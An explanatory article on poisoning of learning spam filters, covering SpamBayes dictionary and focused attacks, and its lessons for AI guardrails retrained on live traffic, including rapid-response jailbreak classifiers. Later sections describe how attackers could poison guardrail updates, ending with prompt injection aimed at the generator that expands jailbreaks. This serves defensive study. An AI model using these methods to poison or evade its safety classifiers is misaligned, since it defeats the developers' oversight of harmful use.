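# Spam filter poisoning and its lessons for AI guardrails that learn from live traffic

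## How a filter that learns from its own traffic works and where it can be attacked

A spam filter is a program that decides which incoming emails to deliver and which to block. Many spam filters learn the difference from examples, and operators retrain them on recent mail because spammers keep changing what they send. Spammers wrote much of that mail, so they supply some of the filter's training data. Some AI developers now run guardrails in a similar way. A guardrail is a classifier that screens the requests to an AI model, its answers, or both, and blocks or flags any that break a policy. A guardrail learns from live traffic if its developer trains later versions on what earlier versions received, and anyone who can send it a request may then be able to influence it.

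### One message, from arrival to training set

*The War Against Spam*, by the Google engineers Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, is an early description of Gmail's defenses. When an email arrives, the system looks up the reputation of the sending address and domain, which is a running tally of how much spam and how much legitimate mail each has sent. It immediately treats mail from a source with a very low reputation as spam. For other mail, a mixture of hand-written and learned rules produces a score, which estimates how likely the message is to be spam. The simplest learning filters compute this score from counts of words in past mail. If the score reaches a set threshold, the message goes to the spam folder; otherwise it goes to the inbox.

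The watch advertisement scores low and lands in the inbox. It needs a label before it can be used for training, and a recipient supplies one by clicking "Report Spam." According to Google's help page *Report spam in Gmail*, the company receives a copy of each reported message and may analyze it. The click also counts against the sender's reputation. Clicking "Not Spam" does the opposite for ham (legitimate email) that the filter blocked by mistake. The next version of the filter trains on the labeled messages, Google releases it, and the cycle starts again.

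Labeling is the weak step because many users rarely click "spam" or "not spam", and those who do are only correcting the filter's mistakes. A spam message that nobody reports looks just like a legitimate one. Taylor and colleagues point out that if fewer than half of the recipients report a new kind of spam, careless sampling could put most of its copies into the training data as legitimate mail. They used several rules of thumb to limit the problem but did not describe them.

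### The same cycle in a guardrail

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the equivalent cycle for OpenAI's moderation classifier, which scores text for categories such as hate, violence and self-harm. The classifier scores a user's prompt when it arrives. Later, OpenAI draws a large random sample of such traffic, masks personal information and scores the sample with the newest version of the classifier. It then selects a small part of the sample for human labeling: some texts at random, some because they score above a threshold, and some because they score close to 0.5, where the classifier is least certain. OpenAI adds the labeled texts to the training set and trains the next version.

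To measure how much this selection helps, Markov and colleagues started from 6,000 labeled public examples and ran the loop for three rounds. In each round, they scored 500,000 production samples and sent about 2,000 to labelers. About 40% of the texts chosen this way broke at least one rule, against 3.4% of texts chosen at random, and the classifier improved faster in every category. Selection is a sensible way to deal with the rarity of harmful prompts, but it also means that the classifier's scores determine which texts people review. Someone who can write text that scores near 0.5 has a better than average chance of supplying a training example, although a human still chooses its label.

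Most guardrails do not learn from their own traffic. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the typical guardrail as trained once and frozen at release. Traffic cannot alter a frozen guardrail, though outsiders can still test what it lets through. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) proposes something in between, where the classifier stays fixed but a separate memory of written policies changes periodically in response to mistakes that users report. The operator of *GuardrailAgent* (2026) sets how often, for example weekly or monthly, it refreshes its stored knowledge of jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get a model to produce what its developer wants it to refuse.

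Commercial systems also change. Anthropic wrote in its February 2026 risk report that it had changed its classifier guards repeatedly and can train on the jailbreak attempts of approved hackers in its bug bounty program, which pays outsiders for finding weaknesses. The security company Sangfor's guardrail, built by Ming and colleagues, comes closest to continuous updating. A retrained model is ready 16 to 24 hours after a failure in live traffic is confirmed.

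### Errors and thresholds

A filter can fail by blocking a harmless message or by passing a harmful one. Suppose 600 spam and 400 ham emails arrive in a day, and the operator blocks everything with a score of 0.9 or more. The filter blocks 570 spam and 2 ham messages. Its false negative rate, the share of harmful messages that it lets through, is 30/600, or 5%. Its false positive rate, the share of harmless messages that it blocks, is 2/400, or 0.5%. If the operator lowers the threshold to 0.7, the filter blocks 594 spam and 12 ham messages, so the false negative rate falls to 1% and the false positive rate rises to 3%.

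Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. Training changes the scores, so it can reduce both types at once. Poisoned training can increase either type even if the threshold doesn't change.

Small false positive rates matter more for a guardrail than in this example because harmful requests are rare. Markov and colleagues found self-harm content in only 0.04% of sampled prompts. That is 400 in a million, while a false positive rate of 0.5% would flag about 5,000 harmless prompts. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which describes a successor to an earlier jailbreak defense, reports that the earlier system refused 0.38% of production traffic, or 3,800 requests in a million. This refusal rate and the computing it required made the system less practical to deploy. An attacker would not need to raise the rate very far to make such a guardrail unattractive to its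 owner.

### Three ways to classify an attack

The standard vocabulary comes from a group at Berkeley. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) sorted attacks on learning systems along three axes, using network intrusion detection as its main example. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) refined the scheme and applied it to email.

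**Influence.** A causative attack changes what the filter learns, while an exploratory attack looks for mistakes the filter already makes, without altering its training. Biggio and Roli's *Wild Patterns* notes that these are now more commonly called poisoning and evasion. The 2010 paper gives an example of poisoning. A spammer who plans to send the line "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" first sends innocent messages with the same words in another order: "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that looks only at single words cannot tell the two apart, so if the operator trains it on the innocent version as ham, it learns to pass the advertisement. The attack fails if the operator retrains the filter too late, or if the advertisement depends on words that are already strong signs of spam. For evasion, the spammer can instead disguise the advertisement, for example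 with rarer synonyms, until the existing filter lets it in.

**Security violation.** An integrity attack gets harmful messages through the filter (false negatives), as the watch seller wants to do. An availability attack makes the filter block harmless ones (false positives). Barreno and colleagues imagine a business owner who mistrains a competitor's spam filter so that customers' orders never arrive. Spammers could also have a motive, since a user who keeps losing real mail may switch the filter off. In 2006 the group had defined availability attacks more broadly, as causing so many errors of either kind that the system becomes unusable. The narrower definition, in which the attack usually works through false positives, is more useful for filters.

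Attacks differ in **specificity**, which Barreno and colleagues treat as a spectrum. A targeted attack concerns one message or a small set, while an indiscriminate attack concerns a wide class. A spammer with a single finished advertisement needs the filter to miss that particular text, but a spammer with hundreds of variants needs only one of them to get through.

The axes are independent, so they give eight combinations, but availability attacks that don't influence training are uncommon against the learning part of a system. Barreno and colleagues suspect this is because an attacker who only wants to cause disruption and can't influence training has easier ways to do it. One is to forge the victim's address as the sender of a spam campaign, which fills the victim's inbox with bounces and angry replies.

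Biggio and Roli describe later additions to the scheme, including a third kind of violation, the theft of private information about the system or its users. Another addition is an explicit account of what the attacker knows, which ranges from everything (the training data, the algorithm and its parameters) to little more than the filter's purpose.

### Where an attacker can reach the cycle

An outsider can act on the learning cycle at six places.

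| Place in the cycle | What an attacker does there | Example in email | Counterpart in a guardrail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | Sends messages designed to teach the filter something false | Innocent mail that shares its words with a coming campaign | Prompts written to end up in the next update |
| Visible verdicts | Sends test messages and watches the result | Checking whether a message reaches the spammer's own inbox | Checking whether the model refuses, or reading a score |
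| The filter's own labels | Gets a message misjudged, so that the mistake becomes a training label | Unreported spam that counts as ham | Traffic that a model labels without human review |
| User reports | Submits false reports | False "Not Spam" clicks | False corrections of the guardrail's decisions |
| Sender reputation | Borrows a good name or damages someone else's | Spam sent from accounts at a respected provider | Misuse of accounts with a clean history, where the operator keeps one |
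| Release of updates | Benefits when a bad update passes its tests | A new filter that blocks ordinary mail | A new guardrail whose old threshold no longer fits |

Email operators faced some of these attacks early. Taylor and colleagues report that spammers regularly tested whether their messages got through, so Google did not sort the spam folder by score, even though sorting would have helped users find misplaced mail. They also report that spammers opened thousands of accounts at free email services to send from a reputable domain.

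Guardrail operators face the same choices under different constraints. OpenAI gives developers who use its moderation model a score between 0 and 1 for each category, because they need the scores to set their own policies. It also warns that it plans to keep upgrading the model, so policies that rely on particular scores may need recalibration. A developer who leaves the threshold at 0.8 through an upgrade may end up with a stricter or laxer filter, even without an attack.

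### Seen in use or shown in an experiment

The evidence for these attacks is uneven because some comes from real use and some from experiments. An attack found in real use shows that someone had a reason to try it and the means to do so against a live system. An experiment shows only that the weakness exists under the conditions the researchers chose, such as how much of the training set the attacker controls, who assigns the labels and how soon the filter retrains. Those conditions may not hold at a large email provider.

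Image spam is a real-world example of evasion. Biggio and Roli recount that in 2005 spammers began putting their text inside attached pictures, where text filters could not read it. Defenders responded with signatures of known spam images and software that extracts text from pictures. Spammers then added random noise to the images, and defenders trained classifiers on visual features.

Barreno and colleagues wrote in 2010 that spammers' known attacks on deployed filters tended to be evasion. They said they studied poisoning because it is unique to learning systems and potentially more harmful. They poisoned the open-source filter SpamBayes in an experiment, and they present the watch seller and the jealous business owner as hypothetical cases.

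The shortage of recorded poisoning is only weak evidence that nobody does it. The 2006 paper warned that gradual poisoning may be hard to detect, and an operator who did detect it would probably have little reason to publish the details. Still, an experiment should not be treated as evidence that an attack has happened in practice, and an incident in email does not establish that anyone has done the same to a guardrail.

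### Why operators retrain anyway

The image spam episode also shows why freezing the filter is a poor answer. Taylor and colleagues observed that during a concentrated campaign, such as a phishing attack on one bank's customers, the source and content of the spam can change hourly. They concluded that a filter has to adapt quickly to relatively few samples. Guardrails can gain just as much from adapting. On test data drawn from live traffic, the guardrail that Sangfor launched in March 2026 missed 57% of requests for help with gambling, a category it had not learned. After retraining on that category, it missed about 1%, and its false positive rate on the same test fell from 18% to 1.5%.

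However, a filter that can learn a new attack from a few dozen examples can also learn a falsehood from as few. Barreno and colleagues pointed out in 2006 that continuous learning lets a system adapt to changing conditions but also gives an adversary the opportunity to influence how it adapts.

An older theoretical result puts a number on the danger. As Barreno and colleagues summarize it, Kearns and Li proved in 1993 that if a learner is to keep its error rate at or below ε, an attacker with arbitrary control over a fraction β of the training examples can in general prevent this once

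β ≥ ε / (1 + ε).

For a target error of 1%, the attacker needs just under 1% of the training set. This is a worst case, and not every learning system fits the model behind it. Spammers write far more than 1% of the mail that filters train on, yet filters still work. One important reason is that the worst case assumes "arbitrary control" that includes the labels, while spammers usually choose only the messages. The security of a learning filter therefore depends heavily on who or what assigns the labels, and checking labels takes time.

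Designers of recent guardrails have accepted some of that delay. In Sangfor's system, each round of retraining starts only after staff confirm the failure, and takes about two hours of their time. Ming and colleagues say they keep this step to make the loop hard to poison. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) is stricter. Signals from live traffic can start an investigation but never change the active policy automatically, and a cap on the number of examples from each source makes it harder for one actor to dominate the sample.

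## Poisoning the word counts of Bayesian spam filters

An attacker who can't control the labels can still mislead a filter through the text of the messages. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) demonstrated this on SpamBayes, a free filter that had passed 700,000 downloads. Every message in the attack was spam, and the filter correctly trained on it as spam. The damage came from the innocent words that the messages also contained.

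SpamBayes is a simple Bayesian filter that scores messages using word counts. These filters became popular after the programmer Paul Graham argued in *A Plan for Spam* (2002) that spammers can get around any other barrier but always have to deliver their message.

### How SpamBayes scores a message

The program breaks each message into tokens. Most are words, though some come from the header, such as parts of the recipient line. For each token w it keeps two counts: Nₛ(w), the number of spam messages in the training set that contain w, and Nₕ(w), the number of ham messages that do. If the training set holds Nₛ spam and Nₕ ham messages in total, the raw token score is

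P(w) = Nₕ Nₛ(w) / (Nₕ Nₛ(w) + Nₛ Nₕ(w)).

A word's spam score is the share of spam messages that contain it, divided by the sum of that share and the share of legitimate messages (ham) that contain it. A score near 1 suggests spam, and a score near 0 suggests ham. Because the formula uses shares rather than raw counts, ordinary words do not score high just because a user receives nine spam messages for every legitimate one.

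Rare words need a correction. A word that has appeared in one message, which happened to be spam, has a raw score of 1, and nobody should be that confident on the basis of one message. Robinson, in *A Statistical Approach to the Spam Problem*, proposed mixing the raw score with a prior guess:

f(w) = (s·x + N(w)·P(w)) / (s + N(w)).

Here N(w) is the number of training messages that contain the word, x is the score to assume for a word the filter has never seen, and s is the weight of that assumption, measured in messages. A post on the developers' mailing list, *Give up on*, gives SpamBayes' values as x = 0.5 and s = 0.45. With these values, the word that appeared once, in spam, scores about 0.84. The post points out that without this correction, a word with a score of 0 or 1 would decide the verdict on its own.

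To judge a new message, SpamBayes takes up to 150 tokens with scores furthest from 0.5 and ignores any between 0.4 and 0.6. It combines the remaining n tokens with a method that the statistician Ronald Fisher devised for pooling the results of independent tests:

I = (1 + H − S) / 2

H = 1 − F(−2 Σ ln f(w))

S = 1 − F(−2 Σ ln (1 − f(w)))

F is the cumulative distribution function of the chi-square distribution with 2n degrees of freedom. If a message has many words with scores near 0, the sum inside H is large, so H is close to 0 while S is close to 1, and the message score I is close to 0. A message full of spam words has the opposite pattern and scores close to 1. If a message has strong evidence both for and against spam, H and S are both near 0 and the message scores about 0.5. Robinson's example is a spam message that a friend forwards during a conversation about spam.

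By default, SpamBayes labels a message ham if its score is 0.15 or below, spam if it is above 0.9, and "unsure" if it is in between. The lower threshold has changed over time; Baxter (2003) lists it as 0.20 in *changing various Options settings*. Nelson and colleagues consider legitimate mail labeled unsure nearly as bad as a false positive, since the user must either sort through it or risk missing it.

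### What 101 messages do to the counts

Suppose SpamBayes has trained on 5,000 spam and 5,000 ham messages. An attacker sends 101 messages, about 1% of the enlarged training set, and the filter learns them as spam. The effect on a word that appears in all 101 depends on how common the word was in the original training set.

| Ham messages with the word | Spam messages with the word | Raw score before | Raw score after |
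| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.83 |
| 200 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| 2,000 | 100 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

For the word in 20 ham messages, the new score is 5,000 × 102 / (5,000 × 102 + 5,101 × 20), or 0.83. Three of the four words start with the same score but have very different scores after the attack. The attack adds 101 to the spam count of each word, which multiplies a count of 1 by about a hundred but only doubles a count of 100. As a rule of thumb, 101 attack messages push a word's score past 0.5 if fewer than about 100 ham messages contain it.

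Robinson's correction does not protect against this attack. It moderates the scores of words that the filter has rarely seen, and after the attack the filter has seen each word used in it more than a hundred times.

Rare words strongly affect the filter's verdict on legitimate mail. A colleague's surname or a project name may appear in only a few dozen messages, nearly all of them ham. Suppose a short email contains ten words of the 20-to-1 kind and no other words that affect its score. Before the attack, its message score is practically 0. If the attacker has poisoned all ten words, the score is 0.99 and the email goes to the spam folder. If the attacker has poisoned only five, the score is about 0.25, which moves the email from ham to unsure.

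### The dictionary attack

Nelson and colleagues asked which attack message would most raise the expected spam score of the victim's next legitimate email. In SpamBayes, adding a word to the attack message does not change the score of any other word, and raising a word's score never lowers the score of a message that contains it. Adding more words can therefore only help the attacker. An attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail should ideally include every possible word, and a dictionary is the closest practical approximation.

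The attacker in this experiment could write any message body but could not choose the headers, and the filter always learned the attack messages as spam. The group assumed that an organization retrains the filter periodically, for example weekly, on the mail of all its users. An organization that trains on all its mail would include the attack messages automatically, and one that labels mail by hand would include them because they are spam. If an organization trains only on the filter's mistakes, the attacker must also write messages that the current filter gets wrong.

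The group took its ordinary mail from a public collection of 92,189 messages prepared for the 2005 Text Retrieval Conference, with legitimate mail from the Enron corpus. They drew 10,000 messages, half of them spam, trained the filter on nine-tenths and tested it on the rest, and rotated until every message had been tested. They tried two word lists, an English spelling dictionary with 98,568 words and the 90,000 most frequent words in a sample of Usenet posts.

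With the Usenet list and a poisoning rate of 1%, the filter misclassified 36% of ham. Nelson and colleagues judged that the filter would then be useless to most users. The dictionary did less damage, because people's email contains slang and misspellings that dictionaries leave out. A simulated attack with every possible word quickly led the filter to label all ham as spam. The attacks made little difference to how the filter treated spam, so a spammer would benefit only if users switched the filter off.

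The 1% figure refers to the number of messages, and each attack message was enormous. Nelson and colleagues report that at a poisoning rate of 2%, or 204 messages, the Usenet attack contained 6.4 times as many tokens as the whole original dataset, and the dictionary attack 7 times as many. These ratios imply that a normal message had about 290 tokens, while each attack message had 90,000 or more. Even at 1%, the attacker wrote roughly three-quarters of all the text in the training set. An operator who looked at message sizes would almost certainly notice this. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that an attack with fewer tokens would probably be harder to detect, although they consider the number of messages more visible.

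### The focused attack

The attacker may instead want to stop one email. Nelson and colleagues give the example of a contractor who wants to keep a rival's bid from reaching a customer. The contractor sends the customer spam containing the names of the rival company, its products and its employees. Once the customer's filter learns to treat these words as signs of spam, it may block the bid. Bids often follow a template, which makes their wording easier to guess.

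To test this, the group targeted 20 randomly chosen legitimate emails, using a clean inbox of 5,000 messages, half of them spam. They simulated an attacker who guesses each word of the target with a fixed probability. With 300 attack messages and a 30% chance of guessing each word, the filter reclassified 60% of the targets from ham to unsure or spam. The best-informed attacker kept the target out of the inbox 90% of the time. Partial knowledge is effective because the scores of the guessed words rise sharply, while those of the other words fall only slightly.

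The paper describes the 300 attack messages as 16% of the original training set. The correct figure for an inbox of 5,000 messages is 6%, so the message counts are safer to rely on than the percentage.

The number of messages the attack needs is less certain. According to the paper, 100 attack messages with a 50% chance of guessing each word led to misclassification in 32% of cases. Barreno (2008), in *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms*, a doctoral thesis from the following month, reports nearly 100% in a larger version of the experiment, with the same number of messages and an inbox of the same size. The two accounts agree that an attacker who knows half of the target's words can often succeed, but their success rates for 100 messages differ by a factor of three.

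The focused attack seems the more worrying of the two. It doesn't need huge messages, it has little effect on the victim's other mail, and the victim may never learn that the missing email existed. However, the attacker must know roughly what the email will contain and act before the filter next retrains. The paper also proposes two defenses. One screens training messages for harmful effects, and the other resets the thresholds after training.

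Both are availability attacks. The follow-up *Misleading learners* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2009) added an integrity attack. The 2008 paper had already noted that such attacks become possible if the filter learns some of the attacker's messages as ham.

### The dispute over Bayesian poisoning

By 2008 people had been arguing about "Bayesian poisoning" for more than five years. Much of the confusion arose because they used the name for any innocent words added to spam. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) distinguished two types of attack by their aim. A type I attack adds innocent words to get the spam delivered, which is usually evasion. A type II attack is poisoning, because it adds innocent words so that the filter, after learning the message, treats them as signs of spam and later blocks ham.

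The best-known argument that padding would fail is about evasion. Graham (2002), in *Will Filters Kill Spam?*, explained that his filter used only the fifteen most telling words in a message. A neutral word like "onion" will not displace "viagra" from those fifteen, however many neutral words the spammer adds. The spammer would need words unusually common in the recipient's legitimate mail, such as friends' names or terms from work. These differ from person to person, and spammers have no way to find out what they are.

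This was a good argument, but some people thought it promised too much. The essay *Spam Filtering's Last Stand* called personalization "nowhere near as powerful as people seem to think." Spammers could also get around it easily by replying to something the victim had written on a public mailing list and quoting the victim's text in full. *spam classification breaker*, a post on the SpamBayes list, describes this trick and reports that it had appeared in real mail, though very rarely. Peters (2003), in *full o' spaces*, mentions two colleagues who had received such messages, which SpamBayes could not stop. Peters doubted that the trick would spread, because targeting costs money and people who post to technical lists hardly ever respond to spam.

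A larger gap in Graham's argument is that it leaves out what the filter learns after the recipient marks a padded message as spam. An attacker can spoil the victim's innocent words without knowing which ones they are if a message can include almost all of them. Personal vocabulary still offers some protection, since few surnames or project names are in a dictionary. That may help explain why the dictionary attack was much less effective than the simulated attack with every possible word.

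Vendors also disagreed, and Graham-Cumming, who had written a Bayesian filter himself, observed that opinions seemed to depend on what the speaker was selling. Postini and Cloudmark, which sold non-Bayesian filters, both claimed that innocent words could get spam past Bayesian ones. Postini added that users who corrected the mistake would then get false positives, which is the type II attack. Process Software, which sold a Bayesian filter, wrote that such tricks had "little (if any) success."

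The first careful test of the type II attack had appeared two years before his article. Stern, Mason and Shepherd (2004), in *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers*, used a public collection of 2,412 legitimate and 481 spam messages. They added 100 words to the body of each spam message and two to its subject line, chosen at random from a list of the 1,000 most common English words. They then trained and tested a simple Bayesian classifier on the altered collection. Its precision, the share of messages labeled spam that really are spam, fell from 84.7% to 67.1%. The precision of a version that ignored uninformative words fell from 94.5% to 84.5%.

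As a share of the collection, false positives rose from about 3.6% to 9.8% for the first version and from about 1.2% to 3.7% for the second. Both versions also went from catching 99.6% of the spam to catching all of it, so the attack made the attackers' own messages slightly easier to block.

Stern and colleagues saw the need for spammers to cooperate as the main obstacle to using the attack in practice. In their experiment, every spam message carried the extra words, so the poisoning rate was about 17%. To reach a similar rate, the biggest spammers would all have to add the words, but each would do better by leaving them out and letting the others do the damage. Stern and colleagues compared this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting even though both would gain from cooperating. Filters that had already learned from a lot of clean mail would also change slowly,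 though a new filter with no clean mail would be vulnerable. The researchers concluded that the attack was not "an immediate danger."

They also suggested a defense based on Graham's point about personal vocabulary. The filter would estimate how easily a stranger could guess that a word belongs to the user's vocabulary. It would then move the scores of guessable words toward 0.5 and leave those of names and private interests unchanged, so an attacker could spoil only the words with the least effect on the filter's decision.

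Slides from a talk by SpamAssassin (2004), another open-source filter, presented the same method to developers as an attack that "does work" if users train on the spam. Graham-Cumming was less concerned after reviewing the published tests, and concluded that poisoning is "real, but either impractical or defeatable." In his own earlier test, only 0.04% of spam padded with random words had got through. Carefully chosen words worked better, and so did attacks in which the spammer could see which messages arrived, but the latter fail without that feedback. He also devised a new attack that worked but required hundreds of thousands of extra messages.

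One of his recommendations was to retrain filters regularly, which is sound advice against evasion because a retrained filter learns the new padding. He cited an experiment in which retraining defeated all the attacks tried, even when the retraining data contained poison. However, the attack messages in that experiment were designed to get past the filter, whereas a type II attack works by poisoning the filter when it is retrained.

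The SpamBayes experiment weakened the case that poisoning was impractical by showing that a single attacker could do serious damage with 101 messages, without help from other spammers. Justin Mason, a co-author of the 2004 report, told the SpamBayes mailing list about the new paper in April 2008. Mason (2008), in *interesting paper*, noted its similarity to the earlier work and wrote that he had not seen spammers use such attacks in the four years since. He also wondered how big the messages had to be, and suggested limiting the number of tokens the filter learns from each one.

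A cap on tokens per message would be an effective limit on the dictionary attack. With a cap of 1,000, for example, an attacker would need 90 messages to cover the Usenet list once and about 9,000 to add 101 to the count of every word. A cap would do much less against a focused attack, where all the useful words fit in one ordinary email. Mason also thought it might be worth implementing the paper's screening of training messages. Van Gasse, a user of the filter, replied in *interesting paper* (2008) that he was already doing something like it intuitively when he trained by hand.

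The attacks would probably do less damage to other filters than to SpamBayes. Barreno expected the attacks to work on the Bayesian part of SpamAssassin, but noted that the overall effect might be small because SpamAssassin combines that part with several other kinds of evidence.

### Word poisoning in real mail

Spammers commonly padded their messages with unrelated text. In *So Far, So Good*, Graham (2003) reported that they were inserting random dictionary words and passages from books or news articles, but his filter still caught more than 99.7% of spam. In a January 2004 news report carried by Information Security News, the SpamBayes developer Anthony Baxter said that at least half of the spam he looked at now contained a paragraph or two of random text, whereas until recently he had seen one or two such messages a week.

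Accounts of the effect differ. In *Spammers Attempts to Circumvent Baynesian Filter*, Hartley (2004), a SpamBayes user, complained that the filter had identified over 90% of spam until early that year but now rated more than half of it no higher than suspect. This is the result to expect from the scoring method when a message has strong evidence on both sides. Montanaro (2004) replied under the same title that he got plenty of spam and had no such problem. He asked whether Hartley was still training the filter on its mistakes and whether the training data might contain errors.

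Developers of other filters were mostly unimpressed. Skoll (2004), in *Random Word Spam*, wrote that a well-designed filter regularly deletes rarely seen words, and that the padding was so odd that his filter learned to recognize it. Zdziarski (2004), in *spam with anti-bayesian parts*, thought random words still worked on poorly written filters but made spam easier for modern ones to identify. Peters (2003), writing about SpamBayes in *Back to language issue (long)*, said gibberish had no effect on scores, although it bloated the database.

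All of this is evidence of evasion in real use. It is hard to tell from the messages whether any of it was also meant as poisoning, because the same words can serve both purposes. Training a filter on padded spam would have raised the spam scores of some innocent words, whatever the sender intended. But random padding has only a weak poisoning effect. If each of 5,000 spam messages contains 100 words picked at random from a dictionary of 98,568, each word's spam count rises by only about five. Stern and colleagues got a stronger effect by using a list of just 1,000 words, and Nelson and colleagues by putting the whole dictionary in every message.

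No one in these exchanges reported a spammer doing either of those things on purpose, and the dictionary and focused attacks on SpamBayes remained experiments. Mason's four years without a sighting are some evidence that spammers weren't using the dictionary attack, since messages with 90,000 different words would have stood out. They are little evidence about focused attacks, because a filter developer elsewhere would have no reason to notice a few hundred ordinary-looking spam messages sent to one company.

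## Poisoning the updates of jailbreak classifiers

An attacker poisoning SpamBayes had to write every attack message. An attacker poisoning a guardrail may have less to write, because a language model can turn each new jailbreak into many training examples. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) described this way of updating a guardrail, and *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reported an experiment that poisoned it with 18 submitted prompts.

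### One jailbreak, a thousand training examples

Outsiders had broken some of the best defenses against jailbreaks within hours of their release. Peng and colleagues therefore proposed that developers watch for successful attacks and quickly retrain the guardrail to block similar ones, rather than rely on it to withstand every attack.

This process, which they call rapid response, starts when a jailbreak gets past the guardrail and the developer notices it later, for example because a person or a slower classifier has checked the model's answer. A second language model then summarizes the jailbreak's strategy and writes new prompts that use the same strategy to ask for other harmful things. Peng and colleagues call this synthetic expansion "proliferation." The developer labels all the new prompts as harmful, adds ordinary user queries labeled as harmless, and trains the guardrail further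 on the mixture.

Peng and colleagues tested the idea on six published jailbreak strategies, such as writing the request in a cipher or working up to it over several turns. They generated 1,000 prompts per strategy from only one observed example of each, then used the prompts to retrain Llama Guard 2, an open guardrail from Meta. The success rate of new attacks fell by 99.6% on average, and that of modified versions by 93.6%. The guardrail refused only slightly more ordinary queries than before.

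Much of the gain came from the expansion. When the researchers only repeated each observed jailbreak, 12% of attacks still succeeded, compared with about 1.3% after full expansion. One prompt from an outsider could lead to as many as 1,000 training examples, which is a problem if the outsider wrote the prompt with this in mind. Peng and colleagues warned that attackers who knew the method might exploit its particular features, but they did not test this. They also noted that rapid response suits cases where a single failure does little harm, since it can only react to attacks that have already worked.

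### What Anthropic says about using it

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) covers the protections it introduced in May 2025 to stop its models from helping people make chemical, biological and similar weapons. To test rapid response, Anthropic took about 16,000 prompts from past exercises in which people tried to break its classifiers, and split them by date. It trained a new classifier on expanded versions of the earlier half, and the success rate of attacks from the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Making the classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took an hour or two, though deployment could add days.

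The update also raised the false positive rate on a set of advanced biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%, probably because the classifier now blocked more general biology. No attacker was involved, so an operator who saw a similar rise after a poisoned update could easily mistake it for the same side effect.

It is less clear how much Anthropic relies on the method in production. Huang and colleagues write that Anthropic's safeguards use it, and Huang is affiliated with Anthropic as well as Princeton. Anthropic's own wording is more cautious. The company wrote in the 2025 report that it "can use" synthetic expansion, and its announcement of the protections listed the technique among the ways it believed it could fix jailbreaks quickly. It did not state in either place that a classifier in use had come from this process.

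Anthropic's February 2026 risk report suggests that few of the jailbreaks the company trains on come from anonymous users, though the section on rapid response does not name a method. Anthropic had made searching past traffic for jailbreaks a lower priority because it had not found the results actionable enough. The jailbreaks it knew of had come from its bug bounty program and other outside testers, and fixing them had taken longer than it had hoped. Bounty hunters sign a nondisclosure agreement and may attack only eight set biology questions. Anthropic has also used a jailbreak produced by American and British government testers.

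These channels would be harder for an attacker to reach than ordinary traffic, although more than 100 hackers a month take part in the bounty program and one of them could have other motives. Anthropic may also come to need outsiders less. In October 2026 it reported in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* that it had run an automated attack system against three generations of its production bioweapons classifiers. The system matched or beat the best human submission on all eight bounty questions against every generation. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks to months.

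Anthropic generated the classifiers' first training data from written rules about what to allow and what to block, not from traffic. Real use still has some influence on later versions. Anthropic warns that the classifiers for its Claude Fable 5 model may change in response to feedback and to what it learns from how they behave in the real world.

### Sangfor's automated loop

Sangfor's guardrail depends more directly on customer traffic. Ming and colleagues describe two kinds of failure that can lead the company to update it. The first is a new jailbreak technique, which Sangfor's security staff may find in customer feedback, their own attack exercises, research papers or security forums. The second is a category of harm that the guardrail never learned to detect. Customers report most of these gaps. For example, a bank may notice that requests for help with gambling are getting through.

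Software also searches the traffic for unfamiliar categories. It measures how far each conversation is from the most similar training examples, groups the most distant ones, and alerts staff when a group reaches 30 conversations. Staff then decide whether the group is a new kind of harm, a harmless change in what customers ask, or noise.

Once staff have confirmed a failure, they write a description of it and attach at least 30 examples. Three software agents, each built on language models, take over from there:

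- The **generation agent** writes about 4,000 examples, half of them harmful and half harmless.
- The **validation agent** checks the format and label of every example. It then keeps all those that the current guardrail gets wrong or is unsure about, but only some of the easy ones. Between 50% and 70% of the batch survives.
- The **routing agent** trains a new version and scores it on F1, a measure out of 100 that falls with both missed threats and false alarms. A score below 90 on the new threat sends the round back for new data. The version goes into production if it scores at least 95 and has lost no more than 5 points on any earlier threat. Anything in between gets a round of corrective training.

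If a second attempt fails, staff take over. People act at only two points, to confirm the failure and to rescue a stuck round. A typical round takes 16 hours, with five for generation, three for validation, six for training and two for staff work. Corrective training adds about eight hours. Sangfor's staff used to need 40 to 90 hours per threat.

Between April and June 2026, the guardrail faced 15 new threat scenarios, and the system closed 14 of them without a human taking over. The exception was an attack in a language that has little available text and that the models generating the training data write poorly.

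Human confirmation may well make the loop hard to poison, as Ming and colleagues intend, but their main experiments measure accuracy and speed, not resistance to poisoning. Anyone can post a jailbreak on a security forum, and a customer's users can send 30 similar and unusual messages. Staff would still have to accept the result as a real threat, but they may confirm that a jailbreak works without noticing that its text is also meant to poison the classifier.

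The generation step also offers some protection. For a new jailbreak technique, the agent derives rewriting rules from the examples and applies them to Sangfor's own stock of requests, so the outsider's text does not directly enter the training set. For a new category of harm, the agent imitates the examples more closely, which probably makes poisoning easier.

Sangfor also trains each version from the same base model on all the examples it has kept. Staff can therefore remove all effects of a bad round from the next version by dropping its data, but until they discover the problem, each new version will learn from that data again.

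### Eighteen submissions

Huang and colleagues tested whether an attacker can poison a rapid response pipeline with real jailbreaks. The attacker can submit jailbreaks that the operator may collect, but cannot influence the harmless examples or change any label. Each submission must also remain a genuine attempt to get something harmful, as judged by a separate model, since otherwise the operator would have no reason to use it.

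The attack relies on prompt injection, which is text that a language model follows as an instruction when it should only process it as data. If the injection succeeds, the generator writes examples that suit the attacker instead of variants of the jailbreak. The pipeline then labels these examples as harmful, as it does everything the generator writes.

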